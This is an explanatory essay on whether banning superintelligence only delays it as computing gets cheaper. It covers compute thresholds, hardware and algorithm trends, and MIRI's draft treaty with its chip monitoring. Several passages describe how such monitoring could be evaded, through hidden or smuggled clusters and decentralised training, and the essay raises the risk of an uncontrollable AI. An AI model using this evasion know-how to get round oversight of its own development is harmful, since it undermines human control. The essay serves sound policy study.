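# The objection that banning superintelligence only delays it as computing gets cheaper

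## What the objection claims and the terms it depends on

Superintelligence means AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies say they intend to, and a growing number of researchers and campaigners want governments to ban it. A ban could be a national law or a treaty, with or without an end date. For example, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". It had 71,390 signatures by July 2026.

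Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which gets cheaper every year, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less of it. A model that only a handful of companies can afford to train today will be affordable for a mid-sized firm some years from now, and perhaps for a hobbyist after that. So a ban that works by restricting access to large amounts of computing power will eventually stop working. Critics conclude that such a ban can only postpone superintelligence, and they often add that the delay isn't worth the ban's drawbacks.

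### Why proposed bans limit computing power

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts those numbers by exposing the model to data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that a single Nvidia A100, a chip that runs at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Speed is measured separately, in FLOP/s, and a developer with slower or fewer chips can reach the same total by running them for longer.

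Ideally a ban would target dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, though they would prefer a limit on capabilities. Waiting until a dangerous model exists is worse, because inspectors would then have to watch every small cluster of chips that could run it. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that no one knows how to verify the deletion of every copy.

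That leaves the inputs to training, and compute is the easiest one to police. Models trained with more compute tend to make fewer errors, and fewer errors tend to go with greater capability. Developers already have to estimate the amount in advance because they pay for it. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud company can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most proposals since 2023 regulate models above some amount of training compute, and they quote an earlier description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

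Training compute is still not a good measure of danger. Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy" for risk and want regulators to use it as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look. A ban relies on it much more heavily.

A compute limit can cap either the FLOP used in any one training run or the number of chips anyone may hold without monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. Four include figures, and the level at which they would prohibit a training run outright ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. This thousandfold range reflects how little is known about how much training compute is dangerous.

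The ceiling on chips is meant to back up the ceiling on FLOP. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for instance, no one may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. (The H100 is a later Nvidia chip, and an H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware with the same performance.) Sixteen H100s running continuously at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount at which the draft prohibits training. Someone could in principle cheat this way, but their hardware would be out of date before the training finished.

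### Two trends and the rules they weaken

Two separate trends make a given capability cheaper. Hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar of chips buys, rises as manufacturers design better chips. Algorithmic efficiency rises as researchers improve their methods and data, so that a given level of capability needs less training compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the annual improvement at roughly 1.3 times for hardware price-performance and roughly 3 times for algorithmic efficiency, although Barnett cites estimates as high as 60 times for algorithmic efficiency.

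*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an example of both trends. Training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Their paper treats the two trends as links in a chain. A developer spends *i* dollars, and the hardware of the day turns the money into a budget of *b* operations, so *b* = H(*i*). The algorithms of the day then turn those operations into a model with performance *p*, so *p* = A(*b*). Put together:

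*p* = A(H(*i*))

H and A both improve over time, so the same money buys a better model each year. The chain also shows which trend weakens which kind of barrier.

A limit in FLOP fixes *b*, so H no longer matters and only better algorithms can raise the performance of the best model the law allows. Barnett describes two consequences of better algorithms. If a run below the limit can now produce a dangerous model, the limit has to come down. And as the compute needed for such a run shrinks, the run starts to fit on small clusters that nobody is monitoring. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough, and Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would then probably become infeasible.

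Cheaper hardware lets more organisations reach a FLOP limit, but it doesn't make a model trained at that limit more capable. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million in computing and a run of 10²⁶ about $70 million. If the price of computing halves, the larger run costs $35 million and more organisations can afford it, so the authorities have more developers to monitor. Heim and Koessler suspect that even the drafters of the EU's AI Act blurred this distinction. The Act lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons for amending its compute threshold, although more efficient chips don't make a model trained with a given number of operations more dangerous.

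Hardware progress directly weakens a limit on the number of chips, because a cluster's total operations depend on how many chips it has, how fast each one is and how long they run. Sixteen chips ten times as fast as an H100 would finish the two-year run above in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting in H100-equivalents, so that a chip with ten times the performance uses up ten units of the allowance. But the price of an H100-equivalent can still fall. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and as that much computing gets cheaper, more people could afford to run it in a garage or back office. Better algorithms also weaken a chip limit, because a run that needs fewer operations fits on a smaller cluster.

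In some cases no rule can be enforced and money is the only obstacle, for example in a country outside the treaty or for a group that has managed to hide. The barrier is then *i* itself, and both trends lower it. The objection is strongest in these cases. An enforced limit in FLOP is a poor model for them, because cheaper hardware has no effect on such a limit.

### Who gets a capability, and when

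Pilz and colleagues use their chain to identify two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that training a model to a given level of performance takes less money over time, so more actors can reach that level. The performance effect is that a given sum of money buys higher performance over time, so those who spend the most can reach even higher levels.

To show how the effects combine, the paper considers three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to push the frontier forward. Secondary actors, such as big companies that put AI into their products, have moderate budgets. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborations. All three want the same "Capability X", which appears once a model's performance passes a certain level.

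- At the start, nobody can afford a model with Capability X.
- After one round of efficiency gains, the large investor can. The other two have better models than before, but still fall short.
- After another round, the secondary actor gets there too.
- After a third, so does the individual. By this time the large investor has moved on to models well beyond Capability X.

In this model, capabilities spread but the leaders stay ahead, and their lead is the main reason for reassurance. If Capability X helps people attack computer networks, the large investor had it first, has had time to study it, and now owns a stronger system that can defend against it. Pilz and colleagues warn that this defence may fail in fields such as biotechnology, where attack could be much easier than defence.

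Suppose Capability X is superintelligence, or close enough to it that governments ban it. After the first round of gains, the large investor could train the model, but the law forbids it. The performance effect no longer keeps it ahead, because the investor can't use its gains to build a stronger model. The access effect continues, so after the second round many more organisations could train the model illegally, and after the third there may be thousands. The investor has then lost its head start and any defence that depended on it.

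Pilz and colleagues describe a similar effect, which they call a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left almost nothing to gain, so smaller developers could catch up with the best. A legal ceiling closes the gap in the same way, but a determined actor can ignore it. Pilz and colleagues argue that even if leading developers recognise that a model would be uncontrollable and hold back, falling costs spread the ability to make it. A coordinated pause probably works only while few actors have that ability, and a long one may need global coordination and strict oversight of computing. Even then, they write, full control "may remain an elusive goal".

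This is the most careful form of the objection, and it depends on simplifying assumptions. The three-actor story holds everyone's spending constant. But AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, so without a ban the leaders reach Capability X through bigger budgets as well as better efficiency. If people obey a ban, those bigger budgets are gone, and anyone who reaches Capability X later has to wait for efficiency gains alone. The model therefore implies that a ban delays Capability X, even though the ban weakens over time.

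The objection also assumes that efficiency gains reach everyone at a steady pace, but someone has to produce them. Pilz and colleagues themselves observe that the largest developers increasingly keep algorithmic advances private, and that others get them through leaks or by discovering them independently. If those developers stop training ever larger models, new methods might appear more slowly, depending largely on whether the ban covers research as well as training. Barnett thinks that some restriction on research is probably unavoidable if governments want to hold AI back for more than a few months.

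### Three claims inside the objection

People who raise the objection tend to treat three claims as one: that a ban will fail eventually, that it will fail soon, and that it is not worth having because it will fail. Each claim needs different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

The claim that a ban will eventually fail assumes that nothing interrupts the trends. Supporters of a ban mostly agree that it would fail under that condition. Scher and colleagues write that if algorithms keep improving at their historical pace, ordinary consumer computers will one day become dangerous, and they use this to argue for restricting research. The dispute is over whether the trends would continue under a ban. A critic has to show that governments could not slow them, or that they would continue long enough to defeat the ban even after governments tried.

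Whether a ban will fail soon depends on how fast the compute needed for superintelligence falls, and how far below that amount the limit is when it takes effect. A proof that the ban must eventually fail would not establish whether that takes five years or fifty. The timing also depends on whether anyone updates the limit. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, accept that new methods would soon make any fixed threshold obsolete, and propose that a panel of experts revise it regularly. One draft treaty that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed has its members meet at least once a year to do this.

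Lowering the limit keeps it matched to capability, but each cut brings more start-ups and university groups under the rule. Heim and Koessler note that the burden on these organizations and the cost of overseeing them could become an argument for raising the limit instead.

The claim that a ban is not worth having because it will fail is a value judgement, which measuring chip prices cannot settle. It requires either that the ban's drawbacks outweigh the value of the years before it fails, or that the ban leaves the world worse off when it ends than if there had never been one. Pilz and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully contain these capabilities, but they still recommend oversight of the largest developers because it addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time" and lets societies prepare.

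The answer also depends on what counts as failure. Someone who wants superintelligence never to exist will see any temporary ban as a failure. The Statement on Superintelligence, however, calls for a prohibition that could end once scientists agree on safety and the public consents. By that standard, a thirty-year ban fails only if it ends before those conditions are met.

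## The case that a ban can only postpone superintelligence

Critics of a ban seldom set out the whole objection in one place. Put together from their various arguments, it runs as follows.

1. Superintelligence is physically possible, and some finite amount of computing is enough to train it.
2. Better chips and better algorithms lower the cost of that training every year.
3. As the cost falls, more people can afford to build superintelligence and they need fewer chips to do it, so inspectors have to watch more people more closely.
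4. Superintelligence promises so much wealth and power that some of those people will try.
5. Governments cannot keep up the watching forever, and they cannot stop the improvements that make it necessary.
6. Therefore somebody will eventually build superintelligence. A ban changes the date, and perhaps the builder.
7. The added years are not worth what the ban costs.
8. Therefore governments should not adopt one.

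The prediction is complete at step 6. Most of the published argument supports the steps up to that point, and often only a few lines address how much a delay is worth.

### The argument from the history of technology

Matthew Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make the prediction in its bluntest form. They work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and they compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way by banning a technology, but the barriers "only delay the inevitable". (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*.)

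Matthew Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, working on different continents, found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Barnett and colleagues conclude that inventions appear soon after they become possible, and think AI follows this pattern. By their estimate, enough computing to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

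This is good evidence that removing one inventor rarely stops an invention. But nobody was trying to stop Bell or Gray, so it is weak evidence about how a law binding every possible inventor would fare. People who make this case therefore also cite bans that failed, such as Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early 19th century and the US restrictions on encryption software in the 1990s. In both cases, a government was trying to keep an existing technology from spreading. Smugglers could carry the machine designs abroad, but there is no design for a superintelligence to smuggle until someone has built one.

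They consider nuclear weapons the best test, because these have no substitute, and point out that many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Yet only nine countries have them, some eighty years after the first was built. Human cloning is a harder case for them, but they reply that it has been feasible for only about one generation and would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They grant that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology with large and immediate benefits, and deny only that governments can forgo it. Their examples therefore offer some support for the claim that superintelligence would eventually be built despite a ban, but almost none for the claim that it would be built soon.

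### Policing that has to keep growing

Matthew Barnett had made a more detailed argument in 2023, during a debate about pausing AI. He argued against an indefinite pause, meaning legal restrictions with no fixed end date that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. He used "advanced AI" to mean systems that can do nearly all intellectual work cheaply, a lower bar than superintelligence.

He pointed to the human brain, which weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts, as proof that human-level intelligence doesn't inherently need a data centre. He thought it should eventually be possible to train such an intelligence with about 10²⁴ FLOP. That figure follows if a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a person spends 30 years, or roughly 10⁹ seconds, learning. In 2023 that much computing cost around $1 million. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs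 that reach the same 10²⁴ FLOP.

The estimate is a guess about what the costs could eventually be. Nobody has an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a brain, and babies are born with abilities that evolution took millions of years to produce. Superintelligence may also need much more computing than human-level AI.

Barnett then asked how long a ban could keep training expensive. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a ban raised the price of chips by 1,000%, to eleven times the old level, chip progress at that pace would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. He also cited an estimate that the compute needed by image-recognition algorithms halved every nine months. Together, the two trends would offset the increase in about two years.

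So governments would have to restrict research as well, and he thought policing it would become oppressive. Small teams produce much of the progress in algorithms and publish it in ordinary papers, so stopping them would mean policing what scientists write. Every country would also have to take part. Governments have repeatedly tried and failed to close tax havens because each haven profits from staying open, and he expected AI to be far more profitable. He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state and would otherwise fail, though he called this uncertain.

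This is a different claim from the one in the six steps. On this view, a ban can only postpone advanced AI *unless* governments are willing to do terrible things to keep it going. He put the chance of a long and open-ended ban at between 10% and 50%. He gave examples of temporary measures that became lasting, such as Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which was meant to last three months and became part of a complete phase-out. He even worried that a ban might last so long that nobody ever built advanced AI, so he can't have thought a ban was certain to fail.

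One reply to Barnett is that states would give up a ban long before they built a police state to keep it in force. If so, the danger of tyranny is smaller than he feared, but the ban is also more likely to lapse.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument about keeping dangerous AI capabilities out of the wrong hands. Nuclear non-proliferation was enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, they say, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI, and they think hostile states can match the best models within months. A government that tried to stop these capabilities from spreading would have to restrict more and more, starting with models that anyone can download and perhaps ending with research papers.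 A single discovery that made training cheaper could make all these restrictions ineffective.

The gap of a few months is weaker evidence about a ban than it seems, because followers catch up quickly today partly by learning from the leaders, who show what is possible, sell access to their models and publish some of their methods. If a ban stopped the leaders short of superintelligence, the followers would have no superintelligence to copy. Kapoor and Narayanan are also mainly concerned with criminals and hostile states misusing AI. Their alternative is resilience, such as better computer security and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and it is much less clear how that would help against a superintelligence that nobody controls.

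A limit on computing could also fail for reasons other than cheaper computing. Monitoring large clusters rests on the assumption that dangerous models come from large clusters, and *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) lists five developments that undermine it: small models, hidden models, augmented models, decentralised processes and models with openly available weights. Some of these matter less before superintelligence exists, since nobody can download a model before it has been trained. Decentralised training matters a great deal, because a developer could use it to spread a forbidden run over many sites that each look harmless.

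### Who keeps building during a ban

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in the same 2023 debate that any pause governments were likely to adopt would leave some countries out. She expected the least cautious researchers to move to those countries, or to stay at home and work for them remotely. Those countries' governments would see a chance to get ahead and would spend more on AI. Enforcement in the participating countries would get harder every year as hardware became cheaper and smaller. She cited price-performance doubling every two and a half years, a rate at which a dollar buys sixteen times as much computing after a decade.

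She also thought that progress abroad would force the countries that had paused to resume before others caught up, and that they would be in too much of a hurry to lift the restrictions gradually. Capability could then jump suddenly because of the overhang of unused chips.

Belrose's argument, unlike the cost trends, gives critics a reason to think the delay itself does harm. If careful developers stop and careless ones continue, superintelligence arrives somewhat later and is built by the careless ones. But she assumed that work outside the pause would continue at a "somewhat reduced pace", so even in her scenario the world gains some time. She was also describing a pause with large gaps. She thought a truly global pause was highly unlikely, and that the government needed to enforce one would risk permanent tyranny.

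Much therefore depends on whether countries outside a ban could get enough chips. Dario Amodei addresses this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, but his answer is hard to reconcile with his conclusion. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies a ban would stop. He concludes that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He can't see how anyone would persuade them to stop, given what the technology is worth and the "lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism".

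His argument is about rivalry between companies and states, so it would be just as strong if chips never got cheaper.

Yet Amodei also proposes slowing the autocracies down for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking machines. The democracies could then "spend" the lead on building AI more carefully. In a footnote he writes that export controls on chips "appear to mostly just work". If control of the chip supply can hold back an unwilling rival for years, it could also help to enforce a treaty. But it can't make the democracies restrain themselves, and this may be the larger obstacle. He describes trillions of dollars a year at stake, and says that it is hard to get even simple measures past American policymakers.

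In January he thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be justified, but only if there was stronger evidence of imminent danger. By June he wanted mandatory testing for several kinds of risk, including loss of control, and thought more aggressive regulation might be needed later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

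Belrose's objection would not apply to a treaty that covered everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a ban, calls for a worldwide treaty restricting the specialised hardware that trains and runs frontier AI in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). Critics answered that powerful states break treaties when it suits them. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff from 1975 to the early 1990s, in violation of a convention against it. These critics argue that if some governments secretly broke the treaty, it would stop the most cautious companies while those governments continued, so the two-year delay it might achieve could be worse than none.

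The two-year figure is not based on a calculation. One supporter of a treaty countered that it would delay superintelligence by at least a decade, since China would need that long to catch up if the United States stopped. The supporter also noted that North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon 21 years after it signed the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The decade is also a guess, and it is hard to reconcile with Kapoor and Narayanan's view that rival states are only months behind.

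### What supporters of a ban concede

Some of the strongest supporters of a ban accept much of the objection. Yudkowsky agrees that shutting down a single company or one country's data centres would not change where AI is heading, so he insists on a treaty.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concede more on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. They write that the period in which AI needs enormous computing power "won't last forever". Beyond the cost trends, they argue that even if governments banned new language models and large computing facilities, people could study existing models, learn something about how intelligence works, and use it to invent algorithms that need far less computing. So Yudkowsky and Soares, like Scher and colleagues, also want to restrict research.

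They also want to let each person own only around eight H100 chips without monitoring, half of what the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows. They admit this could hold back a few people with interesting projects, but argue that a limit set too high could kill everybody.

These advocates already concede that a compute limit alone will eventually stop working, so a critic who shows this hasn't refuted them. But anyone who defends a compute limit without restrictions on research can't cite Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence that a ban could last, because the ban they have in mind includes those restrictions.

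### Physics, politics and the value of delay

Physics and engineering support only part of the argument. The brain is good evidence that human-level intelligence is possible on modest hardware, and nobody in this dispute seems to doubt that something more capable is possible too. More people can also afford training as it gets cheaper.

Whether costs keep falling depends partly on what governments do. The past trend comes from a period when governments mostly encouraged work on chips and algorithms, so it doesn't show whether they could slow that work.

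Whether somebody will always try to build superintelligence depends on what people believe about it. A country has a strong motive to cheat if it expects superintelligence to make it rich and powerful, but almost none if it expects to lose control and be destroyed along with everyone else. Critics of a treaty reasonably reply that governments act on the outcome they expect, and that there is no consensus about the danger.

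A better argument that a ban will eventually fail doesn't depend on chips. Suppose a ban has a 2% chance of collapsing in any given year. The chance that it survives *n* years is 0.98ⁿ, which drops below one half after about 34 years and approaches zero over centuries. Any constant risk of collapse, however small, eventually gives the same result. But the same reasoning applies to every law and treaty, and few people would repeal the ban on biological weapons because it can't last forever.

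In a short piece, *The inevitability fetish*, jodi7768 separates "you can't stop it" from "you should not stop it" by comparing AI with death. Nobody can stop death, but people can postpone it, and few would conclude that they shouldn't. The comparison shows that something inevitable can still be worth postponing. It doesn't settle whether superintelligence is, because an extra year of life is usually worth having, and critics deny that a year of delay is.

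They have to argue for that, and some hardly do. keller, who is sympathetic to the idea that technology shapes society, complains in *Water Above the Ocean* that Mechanize argues at length for inevitability but gives only "a paragraph and a half" to the claim that the result will be good. That passage argues that automation could produce medical cures that greatly extend billions of lives, so each year of delay leads to more deaths. It includes no estimate of how likely the cures are or of what could go wrong.

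Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that the benefits of a pause would shrink as it went on, since each extra year of research and reflection adds less than the one before, while its drawbacks would grow. He agreed that a global police state would be better than a global AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. But he didn't think the evidence for catastrophe was strong, citing GPT-4's apparent grasp of human morality, so he rejected the pause. Someone who accepted everything he said about falling computing costs but thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone could reasonably support a pause.

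In *Technocalvinism*, an October 2025 reply to Mechanize, Luke Drago argues that people can influence which technologies arrive first. If so, a ban that only delays superintelligence could still change the kind of world it arrives in.

### The same trend as a reason to start early

Falling costs can also be a reason to ban superintelligence, and to do it soon. As long as frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips, inspectors have only a small number of large sites to find, but they have more to find as costs fall.

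How much an early start gains depends on whether the ban slows the trends down. Let *R* be the number of times more computing superintelligence needs than an unmonitored cluster can supply, and let *g* be the factor by which that gap shrinks each year. The limit then holds for *T* years, where

*T* = ln *R* / ln *g*

If the gap is 1,000 and shrinks threefold each year, the limit fails after about 6.3 years. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real size of the gap. If governments wait three years to adopt the limit, the gap will have shrunk to about 37 and the limit will last another 3.3 years, so it fails on the same date. Starting early is still useful because it stops the largest companies from building superintelligence during those three years, but it doesn't postpone the date the limit fails.

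If the ban also restricts research, so that the gap shrinks by a factor of only 1.5 a year while it is in force, a ban adopted today holds for about 17 years. A ban adopted after three years of unrestricted progress holds for about nine, so it fails roughly 12 years from now, about five years sooner than the ban adopted today.

This puts supporters of a ban at odds with Amodei's January advice to adopt limited rules and see whether evidence for stronger ones appears. Waiting would bring better evidence about the danger, and possibly more public support, but it would also use up the years when a ban is easiest to enforce. If the early warnings came from a system already close to superintelligence, very few of those years might remain.

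## The case for a ban designed to last decades

The most detailed reply to the objection is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded. They agree with the critics that a fixed limit on computing would eventually fail. They want to postpone superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe, potentially decades, and don't claim that a ban could prevent it forever. To keep the ban working for that long, they would lower the limits as needed, track nearly all the world's AI chips and restrict research that makes training cheaper.

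MIRI still promotes the draft, and its *Summary* (2026), published in May, starts from the premise that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely result. On that premise, a partial ban is nearly useless. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They admit that nobody knows how long it would then take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence. In their plan, the United States and China lead a coalition, persuade other countries to join, and stop those that won't from building superintelligence.

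### What the draft would forbid

The ban prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP can start only after the developer has shown its code and data to the coalition's technical staff, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility have approved the run in writing. The inspectors also check that the run uses only methods from an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach that amount, so a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed the limit by accident. The technical staff can make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

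A separate limit covers models that already exist. Developers usually keep training a model after the first long run to improve it or teach it particular skills, which is called post-training. The draft prohibits post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and it counts any further training of a model older than the agreement as post-training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many were free to download. Governments couldn't stop people from using them, but they could stop large modifications, which take many chips.

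Several models in use in 2025 would have broken the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous, and they think too high a limit could be disastrous. They also expect algorithms to improve before any treaty takes effect, so that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will by then produce a better model than it did in 2025. Arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

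If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, as the authors estimate, a training run at the limit would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. A low limit alone would therefore cause only a short delay, so the authors also want to restrict research on better algorithms and more efficient chips.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the chips are. Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, and their owners would keep them. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do.

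Governments would have to monitor even chips sold before the agreement, which makes the task much harder. They would need to do this even though new chips will soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's total. The paper also argues that asking for volunteers would not be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

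The proposal is to find the largest clusters first. The table compares the proposed deadlines with the time a cluster of each size would need to reach the two training limits.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
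| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | none |

Except for the very largest clusters, the authorities have about as long to find a cluster as the cluster would take to finish a prohibited run. The largest are the hardest to hide. A single H100 chip draws about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city, and the power lines that supply it are visible in satellite images. To find smaller clusters, governments would rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with technicians, and whistleblowers.

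The schedule depends on the limit staying at 10²⁴ FLOP. If better algorithms forced the coalition to lower it to 10²³, a hidden cluster of 100 chips could exceed the limit in 12 days, and a cluster of 16 chips could do so in about ten weeks. The draft's legal text also gives each country 120 days to locate and consolidate everything above 16 H100-equivalents, but its timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters.

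Smuggling is a more serious problem. The paper estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If somebody kept back 1% of those, they would have 1,000 to 10,000 chips, enough to finish a prohibited run in between a day and two weeks. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, an August 2025 talk about an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) said that searching for big data centres "definitely seems feasible" but that he wasn't sure about small ones. He worried that the American and Chinese governments might each divert a few chips to a secret project before the inspectors arrived.

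New chips are easier to track because very few factories make them. The draft would halt production at any factory that inspectors can't monitor. The coalition could cap the world's annual output so that no country could stockpile enough chips to build superintelligence quickly.

Monitored chips could still run existing models, so people would keep the AI services they already use. Inspectors would mainly check that nobody was secretly training a new model. Chips working together on a training run have to exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions, so slowing the connections between groups of chips would hamper training but barely affect use. Scher acknowledged in his talk that this method might stop working if developers get better at training over slow connections. If inspectors can't tell what some chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off.

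### Lowering the limits as costs fall

MIRI describes the numbers in its draft as guesses and expects governments to change them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already included an article on lowering its thresholds as algorithms improved. MIRI's draft also lets the authorities find out when a change is needed. The technical staff can test any model trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to see how much capability a given amount of computing now produces. If the same amount produces more each year despite the restrictions on research, they know the limit is too high.

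The head of the technical staff can lower a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous. To last beyond thirty days, the change needs the approval of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, each with a veto. The veto does protect against short-term pressure to weaken the rules, as Scher and colleagues say, but it would also let either country block the frequent tightening a ban needs to keep up with falling computing costs.

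An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, was less exposed to this problem because a council of fifteen countries could make a lower limit permanent by majority vote. The later draft drops the majority vote because the two countries whose participation matters most are unlikely to accept a treaty in which others can outvote them. As a result, those two countries would have to agree every time the rules needed to change.

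The number of chips people may keep without monitoring would also have to fall over time. *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, another page on the book's website, gives Yudkowsky and Soares's lower figure of eight H100s. Nine would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect very few private individuals, who could still own more if they accepted monitoring. Scher's talk also used eight. The treaty on the book's website and the November draft both allow sixteen. According to the website treaty's annotations, eight was meant to be clearly safe, and sixteen is probably still safe "for some time yet".

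Eight chips would take four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with two years for sixteen. But with a lower limit, inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think finding 10,000 chips in one place is probably fairly easy, aren't sure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. They chose sixteen partly because anything lower looked increasingly infeasible, though they accept that the coalition might have to lower the limit to eight.

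The hardest problem for a ban built to last is that better algorithms make smaller clusters dangerous, and governments are worst at finding small clusters. The coalition can lower the allowance once or twice, but at some point it would be trying to count single chips, and the proposal's timetable gives no date for finding those. How long the ban can last therefore depends mostly on whether its restrictions on research are effective.

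### When the ban would end

The agreement has no end date. The authors suggest that governments could lift the restrictions when several conditions hold:

- Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a record of solving problems that goes back years.
- Experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and against the spread of dangerous systems.
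- A single project, monitored by the whole world, is ready to proceed with due caution.

Governments could add their own conditions, for instance on unemployment or the concentration of power. The proposal leaves the details open and doesn't include a test for when experts agree. Since either the United States or China could veto higher limits, the ban might also outlast the reasons for it.

Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years "might reduce risk substantially compared to the current race". They still want governments to prepare for a much longer one, because experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is. Governments that prepare for decades can stop early if alignment turns out to be easy, but those that prepare for only five years will, if it turns out to be hard, have to negotiate an extension just when falling costs have made the ban harder to enforce. Scher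 and colleagues add that even if somebody solved alignment quickly, governments would want years to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and the power that superintelligence would give to whoever controlled it.

Some researchers think that AI systems could do the alignment research themselves, so a short pause might be enough. Some advocates of a decades-long ban don't rule this out, but they think it would be irresponsible to rely on it. The first systems able to help might not be good enough to solve the problem, and people might not be able to trust them.

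Preparing for the worst is reasonable, but it would require governments to impose the harshest parts of the plan at the start, before they knew whether they needed the extra time. A five-year ban might work with loose restrictions on research, or none, but a ban meant to last decades could not.

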